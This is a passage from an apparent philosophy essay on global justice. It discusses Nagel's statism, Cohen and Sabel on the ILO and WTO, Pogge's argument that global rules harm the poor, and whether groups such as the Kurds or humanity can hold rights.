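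On Cohen and Sabel's account, an organisation that takes responsibility for setting the world's labour standards acquires duties to the world's workers. Suppose the ILO is considering a strict rule on factory ventilation. Canadian garment workers would welcome it, because their factories already comply and their foreign competitors would have to spend money to do so. Some Honduran workers would breathe better air, and others would lose their jobs when factories closed. Inclusion would require the ILO to find out how many would gain and lose, to hear from them, and perhaps to give poorer countries more time or help with the cost. It would not require equal wages in the two countries. Nagel observes that people who want minimum wages and safety rules written into trade agreements seem to be appealing to a concern about unfair inequality, but that their real motive may be to keep out cheap foreign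 labour. Inclusion helps here too, because one way to tell which motive they have is to check whether anyone has consulted the foreign workers.

A statist might say that the ILO owes workers this attention simply because governments gave it the job, much as a charity for the blind has to be fair to the blind people it serves. But that would still mean that a body with no army, police or taxes can owe individuals in different countries more than relief from severe need, which strong statists deny.

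### The World Trade Organization

The WTO can do much more to a country that disobeys it. It succeeded the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade in 1995. Governments had to accept almost all its agreements as a package, including one on patents. They also accepted a dispute settlement system in which a ruling took effect unless every member, including the winner, voted to reject it. A country that still refused to comply faced trade sanctions from the winner.

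Any WTO member may leave on six months' notice. But developing countries could not keep the old agreement, with its lighter obligations, because the large trading countries left it when they joined the WTO. A country outside both had no assured access to its main markets. So in 1995 a government like that of Honduras could get assured market access only by accepting the patent rules.

For Cohen and Sabel, this means that the WTO is no longer just a meeting place for governments. A related article, *Global Democracy?*, describes a new kind of politics beyond the borders of states and "irreducible to their voluntary interactions". This politics raises problems of accountability that the ordinary law on how governments treat their citizens does not address. When a trade rule changes the price of medicine in Honduras, the people who wrote it owe Hondurans an explanation. Pogge makes the more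 serious accusation that the rules harm the poor, but the demand for inclusion does not depend on that claim. A rule that benefits Inés a little may still be objectionable if the negotiators never considered one that would have benefited her more.

The WTO falls short of inclusion even where its formal procedures look equal. Every member can block a decision, so Honduras has the same formal power as the United States. In practice, a few large members often work out a text among themselves, and small delegations see it when there is little time left to change it. Chilton and Davis (2012), in *Equality, Procedural Justice, and the World Trade Organization*, doubt that the equality citizens owe each other can simply be transferred to a body like this. They argue instead that an international institution that creates a risk of wrongs such as coercion or deception needs procedures that protect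 its members from them, and that egalitarian procedures can help. They propose informal reforms to the WTO's procedures on this basis. The equality they defend is between participants in making a rule, and it does not directly limit the gap between rich and poor.

Walton wants more than this. He accepts Nagel's claim that only authority creates duties of justice, but argues that Nagel never makes clear what authority is. Walton considers three possibilities:

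- Authority might be power that citizens have authorised. But then justice would not apply in dictatorships.
- It might be power that claims a right to rule. This has the same drawback as before with a tyrant who claims nothing.
- It might be any power that makes people conform to rules they have no choice about. Walton finds this the most plausible of the three, but he thinks that institutions such as the WTO have such power too.

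On Walton's argument, a follower of Nagel must either accept that the WTO raises questions of justice in the full sense or fall back on an implausible idea of authority. The argument works best against someone who thinks being forced to obey is all that matters. Nagel also requires people to be the putative authors of the rules, and he can insist that the WTO does not claim to act in Inés's name.

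### When enforcement weakens

Cohen and Sabel, like Walton, wrote when the WTO's dispute settlement was working. Its Appellate Body, which hears appeals from the panels, needs three members to decide a case. As of 2026, it had been unable to take new appeals since December 2019 because the United States had blocked new appointments. Panels still sit, but a government that loses can appeal, and the ruling then does not take effect because the appeal cannot be heard. Since 2020 some members, including the European Union, China and Canada, have used a substitute system of arbitration among themselves, which the United States has not joined. In April 2025 the United States announced new tariffs on nearly all its trading partners, at rates that differed from country to country, although the WTO's most basic rule is that a member must treat the others alike. Most trade between other countries continued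 under WTO terms.

If duties depend on enforcement, they should have shrunk. This seems to follow from Walton's preferred idea of authority, because a country that can ignore a ruling has a choice about the rules. It may also follow from the theory of the philosophers Mathias Risse and Gabriel Wollner. As Suttle explains it, people have duties of trade justice because they are subject to the international trade regime, and without that regime, economic activity across borders would create no distinctive obligations.

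But enforcement has not weakened equally for everyone. The United States can raise tariffs and expect few countries to retaliate, but Honduras cannot, and its patent law still follows the WTO's agreement. The rules remain about as hard for people in Honduras to escape as they were, and the grounds for inclusion are unchanged. But the rules now give them less protection against stronger countries.

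Lowry argues that a strong country can still enforce terms of cooperation in such a case. A government does this "from above", while a strong country does it "from the side", when a weaker country accepts bad terms because the stronger one could do it serious damage. The stronger country need not act or even make a threat, as long as both know that it could. Lowry thinks Nagel overlooks this. If treaties were free contracts with no force behind them, countries would have little reason to expect each other to keep them. Since countries mostly do keep them, something must assure them that others will too, and between unequal countries that is often the power of the stronger one. Separate tariff bargains between the United States and much smaller economies, like those that followed the announcement of April 2025, fit this description better than the WTO did.

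Lowry concludes that rich countries that choose to keep cooperating with poor ones must help create the conditions in which the force behind the cooperation could be justified. In practice this means building stronger common institutions. Chilton and Davis's reasoning points in a similar direction, because if fair procedures matter as a protection against coercion, they matter more when coercion becomes more likely. It would also be strange if a country could reduce what it owes others by disabling the court that judged it. Abizadeh and Julius made much the same objection to Nagel about the tyrant who stops claiming to rule in anyone's name.

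So the duties shift to governments more than they shrink. WTO panels cannot owe Hondurans a remedy that the panels no longer have the power to give, but the governments that set the terms of trade still affect Hondurans as much as before and can still consult them.

### Consent and the right to leave

Statists can reply that states agree to these rules and can withdraw from them. Nagel grants that states may have strong incentives to join an international organisation and may lose a lot by leaving, but he thinks an association remains voluntary however strong the reasons for joining. In his view, requirements of justice arise only under a collective authority that imposes itself by force.

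Nagel's treatment of citizens makes this harder to maintain, because he calls membership of a state involuntary only by setting aside emigration. Ruth could in principle move to another country that would take her, at great personal sacrifice, and nobody thinks this makes Canadian law a contract she has signed. If being able to leave at great sacrifice does not make Ruth's membership of Canada voluntary, it is not obvious why it should make membership of the WTO voluntary for Hondurans. Nagel could reply that Ruth has to abandon her home to escape Canadian law, whereas Honduras can leave the WTO, keep its territory and still govern itself. This is a real difference for Honduras as a state, but it matters less to Inés, who cannot take Honduras out of the WTO and would suffer from the lost trade if somebody else did.

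Nagel thinks that international bodies have responsibilities to individuals only through their states. On this view, if Honduran negotiators made a poor bargain, Hondurans should complain to their own government. That is reasonable if the government could have done better, but less so if it could only accept or refuse a package that others had written. Christiano (2015) therefore asks how decisions about international trade could be made legitimately, and discusses fair negotiation and the bargaining that produced the WTO. He treats this as a different question from how income and opportunity ought to be distributed. Whatever one thinks about distribution, a state's consent carries less weight if it had no acceptable alternative.

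The right to leave may limit how demanding these duties can become. Lowry points out that if states are free to withdraw, perhaps after paying reasonable compensation, then common institutions can demand only so much of the richest members before those members would do better to leave, especially if they leave together. He thinks withdrawal would usually be imprudent, but is not convinced that it would be wrong. If he is right, duties like inclusion are conditional, because countries must count the interests of those they make rules with but may stop making rules with them. A cosmopolitan would call this a serious weakness, but a weak statist can accept it, since people without common rules still owe each other humanitarian duties.

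### Whether fair procedure is justice

A statist can also accept inclusion without calling it justice. On this view, trade negotiators ought to hear from Hondurans and give them reasons, just as a firm ought to deal honestly with its suppliers, but socioeconomic justice still begins only with a state. Nagel leaves some room for this by asking whether there could be a form of international legitimacy that does not depend on a global sovereign or a global democracy and is stronger than what the unanimous consent of states provides. He could not see one in 2005, though he allowed that somebody might invent it, and inclusion looks like an attempt to do so.

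If Nagel took this way out, he would give up strong statism but keep most of his theory. Mráz remarks that Cohen and Sabel mainly dispute Nagel's facts and leave much of his theoretical argument untouched. This is largely true of their claims about how much power international bodies have. It is less true of the distinction between strong and weak statism, because no fact about the WTO could show that there is nothing between charity and equality.

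Inés can have a claim to inclusion even if inclusion isn't called justice. People can owe each other things that have nothing to do with equality, as a borrower owes a debt, so she could complain about a secretly negotiated patent rule either way. Calling inclusion justice matters more for what the duty covers and whether it can grow.

A purely procedural norm requires only a fair procedure. Negotiators could publish the three patent options in the table, listen to Honduran doctors, answer them politely and still choose the long patent. If they gave Hondurans' interests no weight, they would have failed to include them, but almost any positive weight might be enough. If inclusion is a weaker form of the justice that citizens owe each other, negotiators must also justify the result, and a very lopsided result would be hard to defend.

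The two descriptions also have different consequences if international bodies become more powerful. Suppose the WTO gained the power to tax trade, or governments set up a body to license artificial intelligence worldwide. On the sliding scale, people under its rules would owe each other more with each new power, and might eventually owe something close to equality. On the view that inclusion is only good procedure, however powerful the body became, it would owe them only a fair hearing until it counted as a sovereign, when they would suddenly owe one another equality. Nagel accepts such a jump, and on his account rich countries keep international institutions weak to avoid it. On the sliding scale, those countries already have some of the duties they are trying to avoid.

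## Pogge: the global order as a harm done to the poor

Nagel accepts that states must not harm people in other countries, whether or not they share a government with them. Thomas Pogge's argument assumes little more than this. He argues that rich countries harm the poor by upholding rules for the world economy that keep hundreds of millions of people in severe poverty when other rules would not. If he is right, the engineer in Toronto owes Inés much more than occasional help, even if Canadians and Hondurans do not owe each other equality. A positive duty requires someone to do something, such as give money, while a negative duty requires them to refrain from something. *Duties to the Global Poor and Minimalism about Global Justice* notes that people who believe in few positive duties, or none, still have to answer Pogge's "negative duty strategy".

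### Helping and not harming

Pogge (2004), in *"Assisting" the Global Poor*, imagines a child lying injured beside a country road, who will lose her leg unless somebody takes her to hospital. A passer-by who ignores her acts badly, but the driver who ran her over and then ignores her acts much worse. Nobody would think better of the driver on learning that the child was a foreigner. Pogge concludes that duties to help may weaken with distance, but duties not to harm do not. So the special ties between citizens, which matter so much to statists, cannot excuse harming foreigners. He argues:

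1. Nobody may harm other people, and one way to harm people is to impose unjust rules on them.
2. Through their governments, the citizens of rich countries shape the rules of the world economy and uphold them.
3. Under these rules, severe poverty is foreseeably much more common than it would be under some feasible alternative.
4. Rules with this effect are unjust to the people they leave poor.
5. So the citizens of rich countries are harming those people. They should help to change the rules, and until the rules change they should make up for the harm.

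No step of Pogge's argument mentions a sovereign. In *Freedom from Poverty as a Human Right*, Pogge (2007) gives a convincing example of someone doing harm merely by making rules, which a statist might deny is possible. A dictator orders farmers to hand over half their harvest for export and, as he could have foreseen, many of them starve. He has violated their rights, although he only issued a decree, and he could have avoided this by doing nothing. Pogge thinks even libertarians, who reject most duties to help the poor, would agree.

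Pogge does not blame the engineer for ordinary shopping. Buying a different brand of shirt might lead to a Honduran losing her job or getting one, and no shopper can find out which. Governments can foresee the effects of a tariff or a patent rule much better, so Pogge blames the rules and the people who support them.

In a 2005 commentary for the Carnegie Council, a critic points out that Pogge's reforms could also be justified by positive duties or by their good results. Pogge does not deny this, but he relies on negative duties because they are more urgent and less disputed.

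### Local causes and global rules

If Rawls was right that a country's wealth depends mainly on its political culture, rich countries are bystanders to foreign poverty rather than its cause. The evidence for this view seems strong, since some former colonies have become rich while others under the same trade rules have become poorer.

Pogge replies that what explains the differences between countries may not explain the overall level of poverty. Suppose the marks in a class range from 30 to 70 under a bad teacher and would range from 50 to 90 under a good one. Talent and effort fully explain why one student does better than another, but the bad teacher still lowers every student's mark by 20. In the same way, corruption may explain why Honduras is poorer than Costa Rica, while global rules make both poorer than they need be.

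He also thinks foreigners sustain some of the local causes of poverty. Until a 1999 international convention, most rich countries let their companies bribe foreign officials, and many let the companies deduct the bribes from their taxable income.

People often point out that South Korea, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Singapore grew rich under the existing rules. Pogge answers that these places had well under 2 per cent of the developing world's population, and that if many other countries had copied their export industries, competition would have made the strategy much less profitable. The warning was fair, but China, with more people than all the rich countries together, has since greatly reduced its poverty with the help of manufactured exports. Its success makes the rules look less restrictive than Pogge suggests, though it does not show that every country could do the same.

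### The resource and borrowing privileges

Pogge's most original examples of harmful rules concern who may act for a country. Other governments usually recognize any group that controls most of the means of force in a territory, however it came to power. Recognition gives the group two legal powers. The international resource privilege is the power to sell the country's natural resources and give the buyer valid ownership. The international borrowing privilege is the power to borrow money that the whole country has to repay.

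Suppose a colonel overthrows the elected government of an oil-producing country of 20 million people. He sells 200,000 barrels a day at 50 dollars each, which brings in 3.65 billion dollars a year, and spends 1 billion of it on soldiers and weapons to stay in power. A refinery in Ontario buys some of the oil, and the engineer fills his car with the petrol. If the colonel had stolen televisions from a warehouse and sold them to a shop in Toronto, the shop would not own them. But Canadian courts and police treat the refinery as the rightful owner of the oil, as courts and police in any other country would.

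The colonel also borrows 6 billion dollars at 5 per cent interest and spends it on palaces. Lenders offer him this rate because the country will still owe the money after he has gone. Ten years later, the people drive him out and elect a government, which inherits a debt of 300 dollars per inhabitant and must pay 300 million dollars a year in interest. If it refuses to pay, it will probably be unable to borrow.

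The two privileges help the colonel stay in power, and they also give other officers a reason to overthrow him. Pogge's real example is Nigeria, where oil brought in between a quarter and a half of national income, and where military rulers had governed for 28 of the 32 years before he wrote. He thinks even a well-meaning elected president could not stop the theft of oil money, because officers losing their share could take over the country and its privileges.

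The mechanism is plausible, but it is not the whole explanation, because civilians have governed Nigeria since 1999 even though other countries still let its rulers sell the country's resources and borrow in its name. Pogge would make these two privileges depend on some minimal legitimacy at home. If Canada did this alone, a military ruler would sell his oil elsewhere, so the main buyers would have to agree on which governments qualify. But the proposal fits well with a duty not to harm because, unlike a demand for aid, it mostly asks rich countries to stop protecting a ruler's sales and enforcing his debts.

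### Radical inequality and Nagel's earlier essay

Pogge does not think that all poverty is the fault of people who could relieve it. Pogge (2001), in *Eradicating Systemic Poverty*, begins with what he calls radical inequality, a definition he describes as "extending Nagel". It has five conditions:

- The worse-off are very badly off in absolute terms.
- They are also much worse off than many other people.
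- They can hardly improve their position, and most of the better-off never experience it.
- The inequality affects most aspects of life.
- The better-off could improve matters without becoming badly off themselves.

The source is Nagel's essay *Poverty and Food: Why Charity is Not Enough* (1977). Nagel wrote that inequalities in which some people starve are "in a different moral class" from those in which some have several homes and others are marginally poor. Pogge's first two conditions capture this contrast between starvation and plenty. He also cites the essay for the idea that common institutions can make radical inequality unjust. By 2005, Nagel had confined socioeconomic justice to the state and treated starvation abroad as a matter of humanity. The two texts need not contradict, since Nagel never regarded humanitarian duties as optional. But Pogge can fairly say that he is developing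 a line of thought Nagel helped to start.

Even radical inequality does not prove that anyone has done harm. Pogge says that if astronauts discovered starving people on Venus, leaving them to starve would breach a duty to help, but nobody on Earth would have contributed to their hunger. He gives three reasons why the global poor are not like the Venusians, and he thinks each is enough by itself.

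Pogge first argues that rich and poor live under common institutions, which the rich largely shape and which could be replaced by better ones. Second, he argues that the rich use far more of the planet's resources and pay the poor nothing for it. The English philosopher John Locke, whom many defenders of private property follow, allowed people to take more than an equal share only if this left everyone better off than equal shares would. Pogge estimates that the poorest fifth of humanity lived on what about 400 dollars a year would buy in the United States, and he does not believe they were better off than they would be with a fair share of the world's resources.

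The third reason is that present fortunes came from conquest, slavery and genocide. Some people reply that Africa would be just as poor if nobody had colonised it. Pogge answers that without colonialism different people would have been born, so no one can tell a starving African that she would have been starving anyway. This also implies that she would not have been better off without colonialism, but Pogge is not claiming compensation on her behalf. He claims only that such extreme inequality should not stand when it resulted from massive crimes.

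### The Global Resources Dividend

Pogge's argument requires a better alternative that is feasible, so he proposes a Global Resources Dividend. Governments would keep control of the oil, minerals and other natural resources in their territory, but would pay a small part of the value of any they used or sold into a fund for the global poor. The dividend would also apply to some pollution. Pogge compares the poor to holders of preferred shares, who receive part of a company's profits but have no vote on how to run it.

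Pogge suggests that the dividend start at no more than 1 per cent of world income, which he put at about 300 billion dollars a year in Pogge (1999), *A Global Resources Dividend*. A dividend of 2 dollars a barrel on the 68.6 million barrels of oil then used each day would have raised 50 billion dollars a year, a sixth of that target, for about five cents on a gallon of petrol. He later estimated that lifting everyone to the World Bank's line of two dollars a day would cost about 330 billion dollars a year, if every dollar reached the right person. He put 1 per cent of world income at over 450 billion dollars for 2005, and 1 per cent of world output would now be more than 1 trillion.

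The money would go to poor countries whose governments used it well. Where rulers stole it, aid agencies could spend it or give the poor cash. If that also failed, the money would go to another country.

Ruth would pay slightly more for petrol and heating under this scheme. Pogge answers that Canada could still compensate her through its own taxes and benefits. If it did not, the fault would lie with Canadian politics, not the dividend.

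Nagel would ask what could assure each country that the others will pay. Pogge's answer is trade sanctions, which need no world government. If a country failed to pay, the others would have to tax its exports until they had recovered the missing sum and the cost of collecting it. Most countries trade too much to gain by refusing. He admits that this works only while the United States and the European Union both pay and help to enforce the scheme. That condition looks harder to meet now than in 1999, since the United States has disabled the WTO's appeals system. But Pogge needs the dividend to be feasible only in the sense that it would work if the powerful agreed to it, and they cannot use their own refusal as an excuse.

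### Dividing sovereignty

The dividend leaves states as they are, but Pogge would also change them. Nagel sees a choice between separate sovereign states and a single world sovereign. Pogge (1992), in *Cosmopolitanism and sovereignty*, instead proposes a "vertical dispersal of sovereignty", in which people divide governmental authority among territorial units of several sizes, the smaller ones inside the larger. Ruth already lives under a city, a province and a federal government. Pogge would add levels above these and make none supreme. Hamilton might run its schools, a union of American countries might control migration between them, and a world body might decide on patents and carbon. Pogge expects this to make war, poverty and oppression less likely, because no one could gain all governmental power by seizing a single government.

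In *Europa y una federación global* (1997), Pogge applies the idea to Kant and blames Kant's wavering between a federation and a world republic on the belief that sovereignty is indivisible. He regards the European Union as an example of the arrangement Kant missed.

When two levels of government disagree, the question of who has the last word can in practice stay open for a long time, though Hobbes would object that somebody must have it. In 2020 Germany's constitutional court refused to follow a ruling of the European Court of Justice on bond purchases by the European Central Bank. Nobody could force either court to give way, and the two sides negotiated a settlement. This worked among governments that trusted each other and had a great deal to lose, but it might not work on a question such as whether to admit millions of migrants.

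Mikalsen (2019) defends sovereign states on the ground that justice between people means not being subject to one another's arbitrary choices. He thinks this requires coercive public institutions to regulate their dealings, and that respecting people's rights therefore goes together with respecting state sovereignty, including non-intervention and self-determination. His premise shows that people need public institutions with the power to enforce rules, but not obviously that one institution must hold all of that power in each territory.

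Divided sovereignty would be awkward for Nagel's theory, in which people owe each other equality because they share a sovereign. If Ruth and Inés lived under different school authorities but the same patent authority, they might owe each other equal treatment in patent law but not in schooling. Nagel could deny that any of these authorities was sovereign, but then there would be no sovereign, and his theory would imply that even Ruth and the engineer no longer owed each other equality.

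### Harm compared with what

To harm someone is normally to make her worse off than she would otherwise have been. In *Do We Owe the Global Poor Assistance or Rectification?*, Risse argues that the global order has not harmed the poor in this sense. He thinks we can plausibly credit it with the great improvements in human well-being over the past 200 years.

Recent poverty figures seem to support him. According to figures Nagel cited in 2005, about 20 per cent of the world's people lived on less than a dollar a day. In June 2025 the World Bank moved its extreme poverty line to 3 dollars a day and estimated that about 10 per cent of the world's people, or roughly 800 million, were below it. The old line was slightly over a dollar at 1993 prices, or about 2 dollars at the new line's 2021 prices if adjusted only for American inflation. The World Bank has also revised its estimates of how prices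 differ between countries, so the percentages are not strictly comparable. But a smaller share of people below what seems to be a higher line suggests a real fall, and the World Bank's estimates for 1990 on the current line are above 40 per cent.

Pogge wrote in 2004 that severe poverty was not declining worldwide, a claim that has not held up for income poverty. He had two other replies to those who defend the global order by pointing to progress. First, poverty might fall because of reforms in China even if the global rules were slowing the fall. Second, an improvement is no defence if the starting point was wrong, since a man who beats his children less often than before is still harming them.

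He also rejects comparisons with earlier rules or with a state of nature, a world without institutions. Even if the poor are better off than they would be had the old trade rules continued, those rules may have harmed them too. Nobody knows how many people would be poor in a state of nature, or which version of it to choose.

Pogge therefore first asks whether the rules are unjust, rather than taking the usual approach of identifying a harm and concluding that they are. The early United States wronged women by giving them an inferior status, even if they were better off than under British rule. In the same way, he says, a global order that produces avoidable mass poverty is unjust, so upholding it is a harm.

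This makes the argument less neutral than it first appeared. If harm means imposing unjust rules, Nagel can accept a duty not to harm foreigners and still deny that trade rules harm them, until someone shows that those rules violate rights he recognises. *Globalization and Global Justice* reports a similar doubt from Risse and the political theorist Alan Patten, who think libertarians are likely to reject Pogge's baseline. The paper therefore argues from coercion instead of harm, holding that any system that coerces people must ensure that they have the basic capacities to reason and plan. Pogge himself answers libertarians by appealing to Locke, whose baseline many of them share.

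The objection is stronger against some of Pogge's examples than others. If a new patent rule stops a Honduran factory from copying the drug Inés needs, the rule harms her in the ordinary sense, because the factory would have made the drug if foreign governments had not insisted on the rule. Pogge also criticises the patent rules for not making rich countries pay to protect the poor from high prices. Failing to pay looks more like not helping than harming, and calling it a harm assumes that Inés was already entitled to the payment. The charge of harm therefore fits trade barriers and the colonel's privileges better than it fits the absence of a dividend.

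### Whether the rules cause the poverty

Joshua Cohen, Sabel's co-author, disputes Pogge's causal claim. He accepts that better global rules could reduce poverty to some extent, but denies Pogge has shown that modest changes to them, at little cost to rich countries, would remove most of it.

Pogge's main evidence is a United Nations estimate, quoted from *The Economist*, that poor countries could export 700 billion dollars more a year by 2005 if rich countries opened their markets. He observes that this is nearly 12 per cent of those countries' national income. But exports are not the same as income. A factory that exports a shirt for 10 dollars may have spent 6 dollars on imported cloth, and its workers may have left other jobs to make it. The countries best placed to export more were also probably not the poorest.

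Pogge replies to doubts of this kind that economists can compare many countries but have only one world economy to observe, so they study national causes and neglect global ones. This explains why there is little evidence but does not add any. He also says that we need only compare the present rules with slightly different ones, not predict a completely different world. That is a better reply, but it supports a series of particular complaints, about cotton subsidies or loans to dictators, each with its own evidence. The combined effect of these practices might still be smaller than Pogge thinks.

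Pogge also argues that the burden of proof lies with defenders of the present order. People make and maintain institutions, so they ought to be able to justify a shared institution that contains radical inequality. This is a reasonable demand for an explanation, but a weaker basis for telling the engineer that he is helping to starve people, because an accusation of harm usually requires evidence from the accuser.

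It is also unclear who does the harm. The engineer's vote changes no treaty, and the rules would stay the same if he emigrated. Wringe, in *Enforcing the Global Economic Order, Violating the Rights of the Poor*, argues that Pogge's claim that "we" breach a negative duty needs a substantive theory of collective action. Without one, it is easier to say that the Canadian government harms Hondurans than that each Canadian does. Nagel cannot easily use this point to excuse individual citizens, because he treats them as joint authors of what their state does.

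### How far the argument reaches

If Pogge's reforms succeeded, nobody would be severely deprived. If Inés then had 12 units of income a day and the engineer 100, she would have no complaint under the harm argument, even if she would have had 14 under other rules. Pogge's earlier work extended Rawls's principles to the whole world, so he has other reasons to object to such a gap. He leaves them out of this argument so that people who reject them can still accept it. Anyone who objects to the gap itself needs a different argument, such as the one in *Global Egalitarianism as a Practice-Independent Ideal* (Reglitz 2011), which defends equality among all human beings whether or not they share any institutions.

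A statist can therefore accept Pogge's conclusion and still hold that only fellow citizens owe each other equality. But he would have to give up the idea that Canada may bargain as hard as it likes for its own people, provided it sends some aid afterwards. Pogge allows people to favour their compatriots, as parents may favour their children, but not by using their votes to keep the common rules unfair. So Canada may spend more on Ruth than on Inés, but not with what it gains from rules that keep Inés in severe poverty.

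## Whether a group can hold rights without a state

The claims considered so far belong to individuals. If the rules of trade wrong Inés and her neighbours, they wrong each of them separately. But some acts seem to wrong a whole group. From 1983 to 1991, a Turkish law prohibited people from expressing or publishing ideas in any language other than the first official language of a state that Turkey recognised. The law did not mention Kurdish, but the ban covered it because Kurdish was not the first official language of any state. Tens of millions of Kurds live in Turkey, Iran, Iraq and Syria, without a state of their own. The law violated each Kurdish journalist's right to free speech, which Nagel counts as a pre-political right. Many Kurds would add that it wronged the Kurds as a people. If a group can't hold rights until it has a state, that further complaint is mistaken.

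### A crowd and its representative

The idea that a group needs a state to hold rights goes back to Hobbes. In *Of Persons, Authors, and Things Personated*, the sixteenth chapter of *Leviathan*, he distinguishes an "actor", who speaks or acts for someone else, from the "author", who gave him the authority to do so. If a farmer authorises his neighbour to sell a horse, the sale binds the farmer as if he had made it himself, but he is not bound if the neighbour sells the barn as well.

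Hobbes says that a crowd is naturally many persons and becomes one person when a single man or assembly represents it with the consent of every member. The unity of the representative, "not the unity of the represented", makes the crowd one person, so a common language or history does not. On this view, Kurds without a common representative are many individuals, each with their own rights.

The chapter does not quite show that only a state can turn a crowd into one person. Hobbes says that some things cannot have a representative until there is a government. An overseer can act for a hospital or a bridge, but a bridge cannot authorise anyone, so the overseer's authority has to come from its owner or governor, and that requires a state. The same is true of children and of people who have lost their reason. Hobbes sets no such condition for a crowd of sane adults, and doing so would conflict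 with his view that people create a state by authorising a representative. In the next chapter, in a passage that Pomona College's *Authorization* reproduces, the members of a crowd agree with each other "as if" each had said that he authorises this man or this assembly, provided the others do too. A crowd can therefore have a representative before it has a state. If the members limit his authority, they have a representative but not yet a sovereign.

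A stateless nation usually fails Hobbes's test because its members disagree. The two main Kurdish parties in Iraq fought a civil war in the 1990s, and no organisation speaks for all Kurds across the four countries where most of them live. But hardly any state has the actual consent of all its citizens either. If "as if" means that Hobbes would accept something less than actual consent, a national movement that most of its people regard as their own might qualify too. He would presumably answer that a state can protect people and a movement often cannot, which is a good reason to want a state but is irrelevant to whether a group is one person.

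Humanity is much further from meeting this test. Every adult alive would have to consent to a common representative, and guardians in nearly two hundred countries would have to consent for the children. People not yet born have no guardians to consent for them.

### Whether humanity is a political unit

The German legal theorist Carl Schmitt, who joined the Nazi party in 1933, argued in *The Concept of the Political* (1932) that humanity could never be a political unit. He thought a group exists politically if it decides for itself who its friends and enemies are, and by an enemy he meant another group that it may have to fight. Every political unit therefore needs at least one other. If a single organisation covered the whole earth and had made even civil war impossible, Schmitt would not call it a state.

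Carl Schmitt writes that humanity cannot wage war because "it has no enemy, at least not on this planet", since the people on the other side of any war are human too. He adds that if only trade and transport united mankind, people would be no more of a unit than the passengers on a bus or the customers of one gas company.

Schmitt also distrusted people who invoke humanity. He argued that a state claiming to fight on humanity's behalf implies that its opponent stands outside the human race, and may then feel free to treat that opponent with the utmost cruelty. Kumankov (2015), who discusses Schmitt as a critic of just war theory, adds that for Schmitt true humanism could not justify any war, because killing is incompatible with human dignity. Schmitt's warning about invoking humanity is reasonable, whatever one thinks of him. But it concerns who may speak for humanity, and it does not show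 that humanity has no rights.

Schmitt's test is also a poor guide to who has rights. A stateless people that fights for itself, as Kurdish forces in Iraq and Syria have done, would pass it. Schmitt thought a people without the energy or will to fight would come under the rule of whoever protected it, and he expected weak peoples to disappear. This has sometimes happened, but making rights depend on fighting would deny them to the peoples who need them most. Infants cannot fight either, and they are still recognized as having rights.

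He still leaves two openings for humanity. His words "at least not on this planet" imply that a non-human adversary would give humanity the enemy it lacks. He also asks who would hold the frightening power of a worldwide economic and technical organisation, and he rejects the answer that things would run themselves. That question would hardly matter unless human beings shared an interest in the answer.

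### Interests that people share

Hobbes and Schmitt both ask whether a group can act. Some philosophers think this is also the question to ask about rights in general. On the choice theory, having a right means controlling someone else's duty, as a lender can insist on repayment or cancel the debt. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Adina Preda concludes from this that only organised groups with a way of making decisions can hold rights. On the rival interest theory, what matters is whether the right-holder has something at stake. For Joseph Raz, whose account of autonomy Blake relied on, someone has a right if her interest is reason enough to put another person under a duty.

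Raz extends this to groups. A collective right exists, on his account, if three conditions hold:

1. Some interest of human beings justifies putting someone under a duty.
2. People have this interest as members of a group. It is an interest in a public good, and the right is a right to that good.
3. No single member's interest in the good would be enough to justify the duty.

A public good is one that everybody in a group can enjoy without leaving less for the others. The encyclopedia's example is a network of walkways that would make all pedestrians safer in a city with heavy traffic. If the walkways cost 10 million dollars a year and are worth 80 dollars a year to each pedestrian, nobody can demand that much public money for one person's benefit. But if there are 200,000 pedestrians, the walkways are worth 16 million dollars a year to them, and together they may have a right that none of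 them has alone, even without a leader or membership list.

With 100,000 pedestrians, the walkways would be worth only 8 million dollars, less than they cost, and the right might disappear even though each person would be in as much danger as before. Raz thinks the size of a group affects whether it has a right and how much weight that right has, though he does not reduce rights to sums of money. Critics object that rights are partly meant to protect people from being outvoted or outweighed. But it would be strange to ignore numbers when deciding which of a country's languages its public services must use.

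By Raz's test, the ban on publishing was wrong even if it silenced only one writer, because one person's interest in speaking freely is enough to forbid it. One viewer's interest would not have been enough to require a public broadcasting service in Kurdish, but the interests of millions perhaps were. The Kurds may therefore have had a collective right to such a service before Turkey opened a state channel in Kurdish in 2009, although no law recognised that right.

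Humanity can also satisfy these conditions. Everyone has an interest in a stable climate, for example, and one person's interest seems too small to require whole countries to change how they produce energy. But not everything that matters to everyone is a collective right. A plan to kill everybody on earth would violate billions of individual rights, because each person's interest in staying alive is enough by itself to require others not to kill them.

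*Group rights and shared interests* (2013), also by Preda, points out that the individualism that makes this approach appealing also puts stamp collectors on a par with nations, since both are only individuals with a common interest. A follower of Raz can reply that stamp collectors have little at stake in collecting together, so they can't put anyone under much of a duty. This explains why a nation's rights are weightier, but it does not satisfy people who think that a nation is a different kind of thing from a club.

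### Their right or its right

The political theorist Peter Jones describes this disagreement by distinguishing two kinds of group rights. A collective right is "their" right, which the members hold jointly, while a corporate right is "its" right, which the group holds as a single body. Many writers use "collective" for both.

Poland shows why it matters whether a right to independence belongs to a nation as a single body or to its members jointly. Russia, Prussia and Austria divided up the last of Poland in 1795, and an independent Polish state reappeared in 1918, when practically nobody who remembered the partition was still alive. If the nation held the right, the same holder lost its state in 1795 and regained it in 1918. If its members held it jointly, the Poles of 1918 had a right based on their own interests, not their great-grandparents'. They had a claim to independence either way,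 but a claim to territory because the nation held it centuries ago is much easier to defend on the single-body view.

The joint view still explains why no individual holds the right alone. Jones imagines one man who alone has a right that his nation should govern itself. His compatriots would then live in a self-governing nation because he was entitled to it, not because they were. He would have a right over their lives that they did not have themselves. People reject this because they regard members of a nation as equals. That equality supports the group's right without any assumption that the group has a life of its own.

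The single-body view fits organisations better. A football club may have an interest in dropping a bad player, and he shares this interest as a member although he would much rather play. His interest as a member follows from the club's. The same reasoning is dangerous when applied to nations, because a nation's own interests can be set against those of its members. A national council could forbid parents to send their children to schools that teach in another language. On the joint view, the council would have to show that the ban served the parents and children themselves.

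Seymour (2025), in *Individual and Collective Rights*, complains that Raz and Jones treat moral individualism like an unquestionable religious principle. He prefers the corporate view of peoples, which he finds in Rawls's *The Law of Peoples*. The joint view does start from individuals, but even someone who rejects moral individualism can see its advantage in this debate, which is that a sceptic has to accept less. Jan Narveson, for example, objects that only individuals can make decisions or have values. A follower of Raz can agree, because the interests that support a joint right are all interests of individuals.

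On the joint view, a group right can also be a human right. United Nations treaties describe the self-determination of peoples as a human right, and Jones thinks this makes sense only if the human beings in the group hold it, since an organisation is not a human being.

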